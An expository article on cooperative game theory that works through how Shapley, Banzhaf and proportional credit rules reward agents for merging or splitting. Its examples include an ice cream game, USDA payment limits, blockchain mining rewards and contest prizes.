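# Crediting coalitions: when agents gain by merging or splitting, and what counts as one agent

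## What does it mean to credit a coalition?

Cooperative game theory studies what groups can achieve together and how their members might divide the result. Its methods are used to split shared costs and to measure the power of parties in a parliament. More recently, as Basteck and Huettner (2023) note in *Coalitional Manipulations and Immunity of the Shapley Value*, statisticians and advertisers have used them to work out how much each input to a model, or each advertising channel, contributed to a result. All of these methods start from a list of agents. Two people may appear on that list as two entries or, if they have formed a firm, a household or a party, as one. Crediting a coalition means deciding how much such a group receives, in money, votes, bargaining weight or moral weight. Under many rules, the amount depends on whether the group is listed as one agent or several, even when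 its members do the same things either way. The members then have a reason to merge or split.

The US Department of Agriculture (USDA), for example, caps what one "person or legal entity" can receive each year from its main crop programs, at a base of 155,000 dollars before inflation adjustments. Tidgren (2026), in *USDA Issues New Payment Limitation and Eligibility Rules*, describes Bob and Sue, who each own half of a farm and both work on it. In crop year 2025, if they ran the farm as a general partnership, they counted as two and could receive up to 310,000 dollars together. If they ran it as a limited liability company (LLC), they counted as one and could receive up to 155,000 dollars together. From 2026, the USDA counts the LLC's members separately too. In another of Tidgren's examples, two partnerships own the LLC, one made up of Bob and his daughter and the other of Sue and hers. Under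 the new rule, the USDA counts the four people instead of the two partnerships, so the ceiling is 620,000 dollars.

Farmers no longer have to choose between the legal protection of a company and full access to support, according to the agency's announcement, *USDA Expands Payment Limitation and Payment Eligibility Provisions for Farmers* (2026), but the change doesn't cover every kind of company. Under the USDA Farm Service Agency's *Payment Eligibility and Payment Limitations*, the multiplied limit applies to "qualified pass-through entities" such as partnerships and most LLCs, and any other legal entity still gets a single limit. Bob and Sue could still halve their ceiling by forming a corporation that doesn't qualify. The rule has to specify whether they count as one recipient or two, because the land and the crops don't determine it.

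### Agents, coalitions and worth

An *agent*, or player, is a unit that the rule lists and credits separately. It need not be a person. Knudsen and Østerdal (2005), in *Merging and splitting in cooperative games*, mention labor unions, nations, factors of production and even the objectives of an economic project, and they stress that an analyst can often draw up the list in more than one way. The definitions here do not depend on the harder question of what would make a group *deserve* a single entry. A *coalition* is any set of agents that could act together, from a single agent to the set of all agents, written $N$.

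The *worth* of a coalition $S$, written $v(S)$, is what its members can obtain or produce by themselves. Expressing worth as a single number requires two simplifying assumptions, which Serrano (2007) sets out in *Cooperative Games*: outsiders cannot prevent the coalition from getting its worth, and members can transfer the proceeds among themselves one for one, as they could with money. A *game* is a list of agents and a worth for every coalition.

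Most of what follows uses a small game from Elkind, Rahwan and Jennings, in *Computational Coalition Formation*. Charlie has 3 dollars, Marcie has 4 and Pattie has 5. Ice cream comes in packs of 500 grams for 7 dollars, 750 grams for 9 dollars and 1,000 grams for 11 dollars. No child can afford a pack alone, so each child alone is worth 0. Charlie and Marcie can buy 500 grams, and so can Charlie and Pattie. Marcie and Pattie can buy 750 grams, and all three can buy 1,000.

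Those numbers measure what each group can do, but they don't determine how much each child eats. That is a question of *credit*, which is what a rule assigns to an agent or a group. Formally, a rule $\varphi$ takes a game and returns a number $\varphi_i(v)$ for each agent $i$. One such rule divides the total equally, which gives each child about 333 grams. The field's terms are easy to confuse. Elkind and colleagues call $v(S)$ the "value" of a coalition, but it is safer to follow Basteck and Huettner, who call that number its "worth" and use "value" for well-known rules, as in "Shapley value".

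### The Shapley and Banzhaf values

Equal division depends only on the total. The two best-known alternatives use an agent's *marginal contribution*, the amount by which a coalition's worth rises when the agent joins it. They differ in how they average these contributions.

The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953, imagines the agents arriving one at a time and averages over all the orders in which they could arrive. With $n$ agents,

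$$\mathrm{Sh}_i(v)=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-1-|S|)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr].$$

The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the members of $S$ arrive before $i$. For three children there are six orders, few enough to write out:

| Order of arrival | Charlie adds | Marcie adds | Pattie adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charlie, Marcie, Pattie | 0 | 500 | 500 |
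| Charlie, Pattie, Marcie | 0 | 500 | 500 |
| Marcie, Charlie, Pattie | 500 | 0 | 500 |
| Marcie, Pattie, Charlie | 250 | 0 | 750 |
| Pattie, Charlie, Marcie | 500 | 500 | 0 |
| Pattie, Marcie, Charlie | 250 | 750 | 0 |
| **Average (Shapley value)** | **250** | **375** | **375** |

Each row adds up to 1,000, so the averages do too. The members' Shapley values always add up to the worth of the full group.

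The Banzhaf value drops the orders and averages over the coalitions of the other agents, counting each coalition once:

$$\mathrm{Bz}_i(v)=\frac{1}{2^{\,n-1}}\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr].$$

Elkind and colleagues describe the Banzhaf value as an agent's expected contribution when each of the others joins or stays out on the toss of a coin. Charlie adds 0 grams if nobody else joins, 500 if only Marcie joins, 500 if only Pattie joins and 250 if both join, which averages to 312.5. Marcie's four contributions are 0, 500, 750 and 500, so she averages 437.5, as does Pattie. These credits add up to 1,187.5 grams, more ice cream than the children can buy. The Banzhaf value therefore works as a measure of influence, but anyone using it to divide a real total has to rescale it first.

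The gap between the two rules is easy to see in a *unanimity game*, whose worth is 1 if all the required agents take part and 0 otherwise. If three keyholders must all turn their keys to open a safe, the Shapley value gives each of them 1/3. The Banzhaf value gives each 1/4, because a keyholder makes a difference in only one of the four possible combinations of the other two, the one where both are present.

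Every other game can also be written as a weighted sum of unanimity games. The ice cream game equals 500 times the unanimity game of Charlie and Marcie, plus 500 times that of Charlie and Pattie, plus 750 times that of Marcie and Pattie, minus 750 times that of all three. The Shapley value splits each amount equally among the agents required in that unanimity game, so Charlie gets 250 + 250 − 250 = 250, as in the table.

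### The core

Both of those rules pick one number per agent. The *core* is instead the set of all divisions of the total that give every coalition at least its own worth. If Marcie and Pattie can buy 750 grams without Charlie, a division in the core gives Charlie at most 250. By the same reasoning, Marcie and Pattie can each have at most 500. The Shapley division of 250, 375 and 375 is in the core, with Charlie exactly at his limit. Equal division is not, because it gives Marcie and Pattie about 667 grams between them, and they could get 750 by buying their own pack.

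Sometimes the core is empty, meaning that under every division some group could get more by acting on its own. In an example from Elkind and colleagues, any two of three agents can secure a prize of 1. However the three divide it, at least one of them gets 1/3 or more. The other two then get at most 2/3 between them, although together they could take the whole prize.

### Merging and splitting

Suppose Marcie and Pattie pool their money for good and turn up at the shop as one customer. The *merged game* describes the result. It replaces a coalition $T$ by a single agent, written $[T]$, and leaves every remaining worth as it was:

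$$v_{[T]}(S)=\begin{cases}v(S) & \text{if } [T]\notin S,\\ v\bigl((S\setminus\{[T]\})\cup T\bigr) & \text{if } [T]\in S.\end{cases}$$

Merging the two girls gives a game with two agents. The merged agent alone is worth 750, Charlie alone is worth 0, and together they are worth 1,000. These three numbers are the same as before, so the merger creates no ice cream. The other four of the original seven numbers (0 for Marcie alone, 0 for Pattie alone, and 500 for Charlie with either girl) are gone because the girls now come only as a pair. Real mergers may save costs or open markets, but the definition leaves out such gains, so any change in credit comes from the rule alone.

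On a different afternoon, Charlie with his 3 dollars meets one child who has 9. That child can buy 750 grams alone, Charlie can buy nothing, and together they can buy 1,000. This is the same game as the one with the merged pair. A rule is *anonymous* if relabeling the agents relabels their credits and changes nothing else. (Shapley's axioms include this requirement under the name of symmetry, according to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics entry *Shapley value*.) An anonymous rule therefore gives the merged pair exactly what it gives the child with 9 dollars. To treat them differently, a rule would need information that the game does not contain, namely which children make up each agent.

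*Splitting* is the reverse of merging. One agent becomes several, so that merging them again would restore the original game. Unlike merging, splitting has many possible results, because the original game doesn't specify the worths of coalitions that contain only some of the new agents. The child with 9 dollars could split into a Marcie with 4 and a Pattie with 5, or could keep all 9 and list a friend with no money as a second agent. Merging either pair restores the same two-agent game, but the Shapley value gives the first pair 750 grams in total and the second pair 875, all of which goes to the child who kept the money.

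### Why worth and credit come apart

Whether a group gains by merging is a separate question from whether it is worth more than its parts. Marcie and Pattie are worth 750 together and nothing apart, but under equal division, merging reduces their combined share from two thirds of the total to one half.

The Banzhaf value gives them no gain either, since they hold 875 between them both before and after the merger. Merging two agents never changes their joint Banzhaf value, and *Amalgamating players, symmetry, and the Banzhaf value* (Casajus, 2010) uses this property to characterize the value. The property holds only for the raw numbers. Charlie's Banzhaf value falls from 312.5 to 125 when the girls merge, so their share of all the credit rises from about 74 percent to 87.5 percent. The paper also points out the matching property of the Shapley value, that the total does not change when all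 the agents merge into one. The three children are worth 1,000 as a group and 0 as individuals, and their Shapley values total 1,000 both before and after all three merge.

Merging can also pay when the pair has no synergy. In a game of Knudsen and Østerdal's, each of three agents is worth 1 alone and any two are worth 2, so no pair is worth more than its parts. They set the worth of all three above 3. Suppose it is 2.4 instead, as if three market stalls on one corner got in each other's way. The Shapley value then gives each agent 0.8, or 1.6 for a pair. If two of them merge, the merged agent adds 2 when it arrives first and 1.4 when it arrives second, an average of 1.7, so the merger pays. With a total above 3, the same merger loses. The pair is worth 2 in both versions, so the result depends on whether the pair and the third agent are worth more together than apart.

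### Two answers

What, then, is the credit of a group, given a rule for single agents? Kępczyński and Skibski (2025), in *Sequential Elimination and Union Shapley Value for Group Assessment in Coalitional Games*, name the two obvious answers. The *sum extension* leaves the members on the list as separate agents and adds up what they get, $\sum_{i\in T}\varphi_i(v)$. The *merge extension* enters the group as a single agent and takes what that agent gets in the merged game, $\varphi_{[T]}(v_{[T]})$. For Marcie and Pattie the two answers come out as follows, in grams:

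| Rule | Credit to the sum of the members | Credit to the whole |
|---|---|---|
| Equal division | 667 | 500 |
| Shapley value | 750 | 875 |
| Banzhaf value | 875 | 875 |

Other groups can lose credit by merging under the same rule. The Shapley value gives two of the three keyholders a total of 2/3 as separate agents but only 1/2 as a single agent.

Kępczyński and Skibski prefer a third method, which removes the members one at a time and adds up what each was getting when removed. Marcie is removed first, when she is getting 375. That leaves Pattie and Charlie in a game worth 500, where Pattie's Shapley value is 250, so the total is 625. Removing Pattie first gives the same total. They interpret it as the damage the group's departure would do to the game, which makes it a way to rank groups by importance more than a measure of what a group can collect. Marcie and Pattie can get 750 grams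 by registering as two customers or 875 by registering as one, but no way of registering gets them 625.

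## Why does non-additive credit reward merging or splitting?

When Marcie and Pattie register as one customer, the Shapley value gives them 125 grams more ice cream, all of which comes from Charlie's share. Any rule that gives a group more as one agent than as several creates the same incentive to merge, whether or not its designer intended it.

### The condition for indifference

Let $w(S)$ be the credit that a group $S$ receives when it registers as one agent, and suppose for now that this doesn't depend on how anyone else registers. Two groups $S$ and $T$ with no members in common receive $w(S)+w(T)$ if they stay apart and $w(S\cup T)$ if they register together. They gain by merging if

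$$w(S\cup T) > w(S)+w(T).$$

If the inequality is reversed, a group registered as $S\cup T$ gains by splitting into $S$ and $T$. The members are indifferent only if the two sides are equal. Credit is *additive* if the two sides are equal for every pair of separate groups, so that a group always receives the sum of what its members would receive separately.

Many rules look only at an agent's size, which might be a number of people, acres or computers. Write $f(n)$ for the credit of an agent of size $n$. Indifference for all groups then requires $f(m+n)=f(m)+f(n)$ for all sizes. Setting both sizes to 1 gives $f(2)=2f(1)$. Adding another unit gives $f(3)=f(2)+f(1)=3f(1)$, and carrying on in the same way gives

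$$f(n)=n\,f(1).$$

Credit has to be proportional to size, so the designer can choose only the rate. This also holds for fractional sizes. Two halves make a whole, so $f(1/2)$ is half of $f(1)$, and the same reasoning applies to every other fraction. As long as credit is never negative, irrational sizes must earn credit at the same rate too.

A rule can look almost proportional to size and still reward splitting or merging. Suppose a rule pays 100 dollars per unit of size plus a flat 50 dollars per agent. An agent that splits in two then earns another 50 dollars. If the rule instead charges each agent a flat 50 dollars, two agents that merge save 50 dollars.

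When credit can depend on more than size, an additive rule is free to value one member at 3 and another at 7, as long as each member's value is the same in every group they join. Zanolini and Le (2026), in *Who Moved the Frontier?*, use this freedom to pay contestants who take turns improving a shared solution, such as a piece of code. Each time someone beats the best score, the new solution becomes public and everyone builds on it. The sponsor fixes a price curve $\Phi$ in advance and pays $\Phi(b)-\Phi(a)$ for raising the best score from $a$ to $b$. A contestant who stops at an intermediate score $c$ and then continues collects $\Phi(c)-\Phi(a)$ and then $\Phi(b)-\Phi(c)$, which add up to the same payment. The curve can be steep at some scores and flat at others, so a point of progress need not always earn the same.

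Zanolini and Le prove that, with exact scores, these are the only rules based on a step's start and end that nobody can game by splitting or merging steps. A bonus per step, for example, rewards splitting. In one real contest, a solver improved a mathematical bound by 0.01 bits five times in a row. A bonus of 50 dollars per step would have paid that solver 200 dollars more than for a single improvement of 0.05 bits.

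### Six people and a fixed pot

Many rules divide a fixed total, so an agent's credit depends on how everyone else registers. The condition still holds in a slightly different form. Suppose a rule gives an agent of size $n$ a number of points, $f(n)$, and divides the total in proportion to points. If a group has $x$ points and the outsiders have $R$, the group's share is $x/(x+R)$. That share rises with $x$ whenever $R > 0$, so a merger raises the group's share exactly when it raises the group's points.

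Six people of size 1 share 720 dollars equally. Each gets 120 dollars, so any two together get 240 dollars, a third of the total. Then two of them merge and the other four stay separate.

| Points for each agent | The pair's points | All points | The pair's share | The pair's dollars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its size | 2 | 6 | 1/3 | 240 |
| Its size squared | 4 | 8 | 1/2 | 360 |
| The square root of its size | 1.41 | 5.41 | about 0.26 | about 188 |
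| One, whatever its size | 1 | 5 | 1/5 | 144 |

Knudsen and Østerdal call a rule *merging-proof* if no group can gain in total by merging into one agent, and *splitting-proof* if no agent can gain by splitting into several. The squares rule is splitting-proof but rewards mergers. The last two rules are merging-proof but reward splits. Only the linear rule is both merging-proof and splitting-proof.

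The first three rules appear in *An Axiomatic Approach to Block Rewards* (Chen, Papadimitriou and Roughgarden, 2019), which studies how a blockchain such as Bitcoin should divide the reward for each new block among its miners, the operators whose computers compete to produce it. In that setting, an agent's size is its computing power. The paper proves that no other rule, even one that doesn't use points, removes both the incentive to merge and the incentive to split, if the rule ignores names and always pays out the whole reward.

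Suppose every miner is split into pieces of size 1. Identical pieces get identical shares, so each of the $m$ pieces gets $1/m$. Now suppose one miner of size $h$ is put back together. If the rule gave that miner more than $h/m$, its pieces would have gained by merging, and if it gave less, the miner would gain by splitting. The miner must therefore get exactly $h/m$, which leaves $1/m$ for each of the remaining pieces, and the same reasoning applies to the next miner. O'Neill reached a similar conclusion in 1982 about creditors' claims on a bankrupt estate, as *Bankruptcy Rules for Strategic Agents* (2026) recounts.

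### The race to merge or multiply

Under the squares rule, the pair's extra 120 dollars come from the four outsiders, who drop from 120 dollars to 90 each. The outsiders can merge too. If the members of each agent divide its money equally, each person ends up with the following amounts, in dollars:

| How the six people register | Each member of the largest agents | Each other person |
|---|---|---|
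| Six singles | 120 | none left |
| One pair, four singles | 180 | 90 |
| Two pairs, two singles | 144 | 72 |
| Three pairs | 120 | none left |
| A group of four and a pair | 144 | 72 |
| All six as one agent | 120 | none left |

Each pair gains by forming. The last two singles, for example, go from 72 dollars to 120 when they pair up. But once everyone has paired up, everyone gets the same amount as before any pairs formed.

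They may not stay there, because two of the pairs can merge again and take 576 dollars between them. The remaining pair gets the other 144 dollars. The group of four would lose by admitting that pair on equal terms, because the two groups already hold the whole pot and there is no more money to gain. The pair would do better to lure away half of the four by offering a more generous split. However the three pairs divide the 720 dollars, some two of them hold at most 480 and could get 576 by merging. The same problem arose with the three agents any two of whom could take a prize, where the core was empty. Nothing in the rule ends this regrouping, though a binding agreement among all six people could.

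With one point per registered agent, people gain by splitting instead. The first person to add a second name goes from 1/6 of the pot to 2/7, or from 120 dollars to about 206. Once all six have two names, each has 2/12 of the pot, which is 120 dollars again. If names are free, nothing stops them from adding more.

Suppose instead that each name costs 10 dollars. A person with $k$ names, facing $K$ names held by the others, keeps

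$$\frac{720\,k}{K+k}-10k.$$

If the other five people have ten names each, the sixth person's best reply is also ten names, which bring in 120 dollars and cost 100. Ten names each is therefore an equilibrium, and everybody keeps 20 dollars. With one name each, they would all have kept 110. Together they spend 600 of the 720 dollars on names, but each person's share is the same as it would be with one name each. Cheaper names don't help here, because at 5 dollars a name each person buys twenty and the total bill is still 600 dollars.

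Operators of software agents face the same incentive when their agents draw on a shared capacity and each agent has the same limit, because an operator's share grows with the number of agents it runs. *Irreducible Governance Structure for Autonomous Agent Systems* (2026) proves that an allocation rule cannot guarantee equal shares to operators who run different numbers of agents if it ignores who controls each agent.

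The same rule can reward some agents for merging and others for splitting, depending on where they stand. Rank-based prizes are a common example. In an example from Zanolini and Le, Carol raises the best score in a contest from 0 to 4, and Alice then raises it from 4 to 14 in two steps of 5. The first and second prizes are $600 and $400. If Alice enters under one name, she wins $600 and Carol wins $400. If she enters each step under a different name, both names beat Carol and Alice wins both prizes.

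Zanolini and Le also replayed the record of one track of a real contest under its published prize schedule. The winner of one period would have collected $9,600 instead of $6,000 by using two names. Two other solvers could have profited by pooling their work under one name to reach second prize. The replay gives no evidence that anyone did either.

### Real synergy and gains made by the rule

None of these mergers increased what the agents could produce, but real mergers often do, and then it matters how much of the gain comes from the rule. The *rule-made* gain is whatever a group gains in the merged game, where no coalition's worth changes. The *synergy* is what the groups can produce together beyond what they produce apart, $v(S\cup T)-v(S)-v(T)$, and it depends on their abilities and resources, not on how they register. In a fixed pot, a rule-made gain is always somebody else's loss,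 but synergy need not make anyone worse off.

A coalition that forms to obtain more credit, whether or not it produces more, can be called a *cabal*. Under the squares rule, two of the six people would gain 120 dollars by forming one, so they would do it even if running a joint organization cost them 100 dollars. Under the square-root rule, they would lose about 52 dollars by merging. If they could save 40 dollars by sharing an office, but only if they registered as one agent, they would stay apart and forgo the saving. Under the linear rule, they would merge whenever the merger saved more than it cost.

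Bitcoin's mining pools are harder to classify. Bitcoin gives the whole reward for a block to a single miner, and each miner's chance of winning is proportional to its computing power, so miners gain nothing on average by merging. Yet most of them join pools, which Chen and colleagues attribute mainly to risk aversion. A small miner working alone might wait twenty years for a first payment. Two equal miners who merge exchange a chance $q$ of the full reward for a chance $2q$ of half of it, which appeals to anyone who values half the reward at more than half as much as the whole.

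They prove that if miners are risk-averse in this way, no rule that ignores names and gives the whole reward to at most one miner can remove both incentives, unless it never pays anyone. Paying every miner a fixed fraction of each reward does remove them. A pool makes its members better off, and outsiders lose nothing on average, so this isn't a transfer like the one under the squares rule. It isn't quite synergy either, since the pool protects its members from a risk created by the rule's own lottery.

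*Split-Merge Dynamics for Shapley-Fair Coalition Formation* (Zhu and Han, 2026) models agents who repeatedly regroup, merging only for real surplus. Two groups merge if $v(A\cup B)>v(A)+v(B)$, which is the merging condition from above with worth in place of credit. Before merging, each group expels any member whose Shapley value within the group is negative, meaning the member on average lowers the worth of those it joins. If these expulsions leave someone else with a negative value, the whole group dissolves into individuals.

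The paper's convergence theorem shows that, after finitely many rounds, this process reaches either an arrangement in which nobody has a negative value and no two groups gain by merging, or a cycle in which the total of the negative values and the total worth stay the same. The proof ranks arrangements first by how small the negative values are and then by total worth. There are only finitely many arrangements, so if no round lowers the rank, it must eventually stop changing. In a simulation with ten agents, the arrangement stopped changing after a single round of splits.

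Mergers can create new negative values, however, and the proof assumes that they never do. Consider three agents who are worth 9, 9 and 0 alone. The first two are worth 20 together, either of them is worth 0 with the third, and all three are worth 21. The first two merge, because 20 is more than 18. The third then joins them, because 21 is more than 20. But the third agent's Shapley value in this group is $-8/3$, because it adds nothing when it arrives first, subtracts 9 when it arrives second and adds 1 when it arrives last. The group therefore expels it, but then has a reason to take it back, because 21 is still more than 20.

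No arrangement of these three agents passes both tests, so the process can't settle. The tests conflict because the merging test counts only what the third agent adds to the existing pair, while the Shapley value also counts what it adds when it joins a single agent. The theorem therefore supports convergence in games where the two tests don't conflict like this, but it doesn't show that groups will settle whenever they merge for real surplus and expel members who are a burden.

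### Dividing the gain, trusting partners and paying the costs

The merging condition compares totals, but each member cares about their own share. Under the squares rule the first pair receives 360 dollars, and neither partner will accept less than the 120 dollars each had before merging. They have to agree on a division and trust each other to keep to it once the money arrives. If they can't transfer the credit, as with a seat on a committee, they may have no way to share it.

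Economists have studied this problem in contests where allies first fight an outsider and then have to share the prize. In *On the Formation of Alliances in Conflict and Contests*, Skaperdas (1998) considers three players with fixed resources. Two of them ally against the third if and only if the contest has increasing returns, so that pooling their resources gives them a higher chance of winning than their separate chances added together. This is the same merging condition as before, with the chance of winning as the credit.

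The result changes if players choose how much effort to put in and the winning allies must then compete for a prize they can't divide. In *Endogenous Alliances in Survival Contests*, Konishi and Pan (2021) discuss a three-player model by Esteban and Sákovics (2003) in which no alliance forms if the allies' efforts are perfect substitutes. Konishi and Pan find that alliances can form when the allies' efforts complement each other to a moderate degree. According to Boudreau and Sanders, in *Tullock contest alliances with proportional prize-sharing agreements*, agreeing to share the prize in proportion to what each ally put in can also make an alliance worthwhile.

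Laboratory experiments suggest that allies find it easier to maintain trust before a victory than after it. In *Brothers in Arms*, Ke, Konrad and Morath found that allies facing a common enemy shirked far less than standard theory predicts, but that their solidarity could disappear once the enemy was gone. In another experiment (Ke, Konrad and Morath, 2015), victorious allies were more likely to fight each other if the peaceful division was unequal, and expecting such a fight made them less effective against the enemy. Unenforced promises not to attack each other made no difference. Partners who form a company with a written contract are better off than partners who rely on each other's word.

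Drawing up contracts and setting up companies costs money, though, so a merger is worthwhile only if the extra credit exceeds the cost. *Estimating Endogenous Coalitional Mergers* (2021) simulates mergers among firms that can collect a subsidy if they meet a size threshold. With a smaller subsidy, only four groups form, and some firms stay on their own because merging would cost them too much. A rule that departs only slightly from additivity may therefore provoke no mergers among firms that need lawyers to merge, but could still be worth exploiting for someone who can open a second account in a minute.

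## Which mergers and splits pay under the Shapley and Banzhaf values?

Under the Shapley value, Marcie and Pattie gain 125 grams of ice cream by merging, but two of the three keyholders lose by merging. Whether agents gain or lose depends on what they produce together with outsiders, beyond what smaller groups could already produce.

### Harsanyi dividends

The *Harsanyi dividend* of a coalition, named after the economist John Harsanyi, is the part of its worth that isn't already present in its smaller coalitions. As *Beyond Shapley Values* (2025) explains, one works dividends out from the bottom up. A single agent's dividend is its own worth. A pair's dividend is the pair's worth minus the dividends of its two members, and in general

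$$\Delta(S)=v(S)-\sum_{\emptyset\neq T\subsetneq S}\Delta(T).$$

In the ice cream game, the dividends are the weights used earlier to write the game as a sum of unanimity games. Each child alone has a dividend of 0, and each pair's dividend is its whole worth (500, 500 and 750). These add up to 1,750, but the three children together can buy only 1,000 grams, so their dividend as a group of three is −750. This corrects for counting each child's money in two pairs when the child can spend it only once.

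Earlier, the Shapley value split each of these amounts equally among the agents involved. *Fair Indivisible Payoffs through Shapley Value* (2025) gives the reason. In the unanimity game of a coalition $S$, outsiders never make a difference, so they get nothing. The members are interchangeable and must share a total of 1, so each gets $1/|S|$. The Shapley value of a sum of games is the sum of their Shapley values, so the same division applies to each dividend separately:

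$$\mathrm{Sh}_i(v)=\sum_{S\ni i}\frac{\Delta(S)}{|S|}.$$

Each registered agent counts once, so a group with more registered agents gets more of every positive dividend it shares with outsiders, but also bears more of every negative one.

This accounts for all of the 125 grams. As separate agents, Marcie and Pattie bear two thirds of the −750, or 500 grams. Once they merge, only two agents share it, so they bear half, or 375. The other dividends give them the same amount before and after the merger, because the girls keep all of their own 750 and each of the 500s is split equally between Charlie and one other agent. Any two of the children would gain the same 125 grams by merging.

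The merger hides the −750. The two-agent game has a dividend of 750 for the merged girls and one of 250 (500 + 500 − 750) for the girls with Charlie. Dividends are calculated by Möbius inversion, a general technique for recovering the contributions of parts from totals. *A Mereological Approach to Higher-Order Structure in Complex Systems* (Jansma, 2025) shows that how one divides a system into parts determines the interactions one finds in it. Someone who sees only the two-agent game can't tell whether the 250 came from one positive dividend or from several that partly canceled out.

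### Merging under the Shapley value

The same calculation works for any merger. Take a coalition of $s$ agents, $t$ of whom belong to the merging group. As separate agents, they get $t/s$ of its dividend. After the merger, the coalition has $s-t+1$ agents, and the merged agent gets one equal share. The group's part of the dividend changes by

$$\frac{1}{s-t+1}-\frac{t}{s}=-\frac{(t-1)(s-t)}{s(s-t+1)}.$$

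This is zero if the coalition contains only one of the merging agents ($t=1$) or no outsiders ($t=s$). In every other case it is negative. For a merging pair, the parts are as follows:

| Coalition that produces the dividend | The pair's part when separate | The pair's part when merged |
|---|---|---|
| The pair alone | All | All |
| The pair and one outsider | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| The pair and two outsiders | 1/2 | 1/3 |
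| The pair and three outsiders | 2/5 | 1/4 |

The merging agents thus give up part of every dividend that at least two of them share with an outsider. This is a loss if the dividend is positive and a gain if it is negative. *Fair Indivisible Payoffs through Shapley Value* calls a game *positive* if none of its dividends is negative. By the formula, no merger in such a game can benefit the merging agents.

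Knudsen and Østerdal give one example in which agents gain by merging and another in which they gain by splitting. In the merging example, four agents are worth 1 each, any two are worth 3, any three are worth 6, and all four are worth 9. By symmetry, each agent's Shapley value is 9/4, so any two get 9/2 in total. If two of them merge, the merged agent gets 14/3, which is 1/6 more.

The gain comes from how the dividend of the four-agent group is divided. The dividends are 1 for each single agent, 3 − 2 = 1 for each pair, 6 − 3 − 3 = 0 for each group of three, and 9 − 4 − 6 = −1 for all four. Merging cuts the pair's share of that −1 from a half to a third, so the pair gains 1/6. The two outsiders together lose the same amount, each falling from 9/4 to 13/6.

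The merger pays even though the game is *convex*, meaning that an agent never adds less to a larger coalition than to a smaller one inside it. Successive agents add 1, 2, 3 and 3. The amount added rises by 1, by 1 again, and then by 0, and the −1 is the change from 1 to 0. Convexity alone therefore doesn't protect the Shapley value against mergers, as Knudsen and Østerdal note.

The other example is the earlier game in which a single agent is worth 1, a pair is worth 2, and all three agents are worth $a>3$. Two agents get $2a/3$ in total when they are separate, but only $(a+1)/2$ when they merge. The single dividends are 1, the pair dividends are 0, and the dividend of all three is $a-3$, so the pair loses $(a-3)/6$ by merging. If $a$ is 6, the pair's total falls from 4 to 3.5. An agent in the merged pair's position would gain by splitting.

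A group can't change its total in this way by moving worth among its own members. In an example from Basteck and Huettner, a company divides credit for its sales among search, display and email advertising. The managers of search and email try to raise their joint credit by attributing 12 points that the two channels earned together to email alone. Raising email's score by 12 in every combination without search raises the email dividend by 12 and lowers the search-and-email dividend by 12, so the two managers get the same total as before.

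Search and email can gain if they also misstate how email works with display. Suppose they raise email's own score by 12 but leave the joint score of email and display unchanged. The dividend of email and display then falls by 12, and the dividend of all three rises by 12. Search and email together receive half of the first dividend and two-thirds of the second, so they lose 6 points and gain 8. As with a merger, the net gain of 2 comes from a change in the dividends the group shares with an outsider.

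### Splitting a required agent

Splitting pays most clearly when every piece is indispensable. Suppose a project needs all of $n$ agents, and one of them splits into $k$ agents, all of whom the project now needs. Her Shapley value was $1/n$. There are now $n+k-1$ required agents, and she controls $k$ of them, so her total is $k/(n+k-1)$. The split multiplies her credit by

$$\frac{nk}{n+k-1}.$$

*Quotient Semivalues for False-Name-Resistant Data Attribution* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) applies this formula to sellers of training data who could divide a dataset among several accounts. With two required sellers, one who splits into two accounts raises her total share from 1/2 to 2/3, and it approaches the whole prize as she adds more accounts. A seller who owns both a text and its translation might split them this way if neither is useful without the other.

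Each extra name brings in less than the one before, so even a small charge per name eventually stops her from adding more. If the prize is 600 dollars, she gets 300 dollars with one name, and a second name adds 100, a third adds 50 and a fourth adds 30. If each extra name costs 40 dollars, she stops at three names and keeps 370 dollars after paying 80 for the two extra ones.

By contrast, she loses if she splits into two names that hold identical files, either of which is enough when combined with the other seller's data. Each name then forms a pair with the other seller that has a dividend of 1, and the coalition of all three has a dividend of −1. Her two names together get 1/2 + 1/2 − 2/3 = 1/3, less than the 1/2 she had under one name, because neither of them is indispensable and the other seller still is.

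Although splitting into copies hurts a seller who faces a partner, it helps one who faces a competitor with the same file. If either seller can provide everything, each gets 1/2. A seller who adds a copy under another name then holds two of three interchangeable entries and gets 2/3.

### What outsiders do to the pair

For two agents, the results so far fit a condition from Segal (2003), in *Collusion, Exclusion, and Inclusion in Random-Order Bargaining*. The *complementarity* of agents $i$ and $j$, when the agents in $S$ are already present, is what the two add together beyond what they would add one at a time:

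$$C_{ij}(S)=v(S\cup\{i,j\})-v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S\cup\{j\})+v(S).$$

Merging agents gain if other agents reduce this complementarity and lose if other agents increase it. Segal calls this a third-difference condition, because complementarity is a difference of differences and the condition depends on how it changes when another agent arrives.

Marcie and Pattie have a complementarity of 750 when Charlie is absent, since neither can buy anything alone. When he is present, either girl adds 500 and both add 1,000, so their complementarity is 0. Charlie can substitute for either girl as the other's partner, and the merger stops him from doing so. The third keyholder has the opposite effect on the other two. When the third is absent, one or two keys are worth nothing, so the complementarity is 0. When the third is present, it is 1.

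When agents arrive in a random order, the gain from merging is half the average drop in the pair's complementarity between the first member's arrival and the second's. Charlie arrives between the two girls in a third of all orders, and the drop is then 750 grams, so the average drop is 250 grams and the gain is 125. If some outsiders raise the complementarity and others lower it, the pair gains by merging only if the average drop is positive.

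Segal also separates two rights that a merger combines. Under *exclusion*, Marcie can keep Pattie's money out of any purchase that Marcie isn't part of, but can't spend it herself. Charlie and Pattie can then no longer buy a pack without her, so Charlie loses about 83 grams. Under *inclusion*, Marcie can spend Pattie's money whenever she likes, but can't stop Pattie from spending it with Charlie. Charlie then loses about 42 grams. According to an earlier version of Segal's paper, the profit from a full merger is the sum of the two, here 83 + 42 = 125 grams. Two thirds of the girls' gain from merging therefore comes from the power to keep Pattie away from Charlie, and they could get that much through an exclusive contract without pooling any money.

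The members of a group don't have to agree to act as one. Flores, Molina and Tejada (2014), in *The Shapley Group Value*, consider an outside coordinator, such as a police force that turns several members of a criminal network into double agents. These members may not know about one another, but the coordinator can use them as a unit and compare their value as a group with the sum of their individual values.

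Merging is more complicated when several groups do it at once. In *On merge properties of the Shapley value*, Derks and Tijs (2000) partition all the agents into groups and look for conditions on the game and the partition under which merging is beneficial. They also identify two classes of games from telecommunications in which agents can merge without loss.

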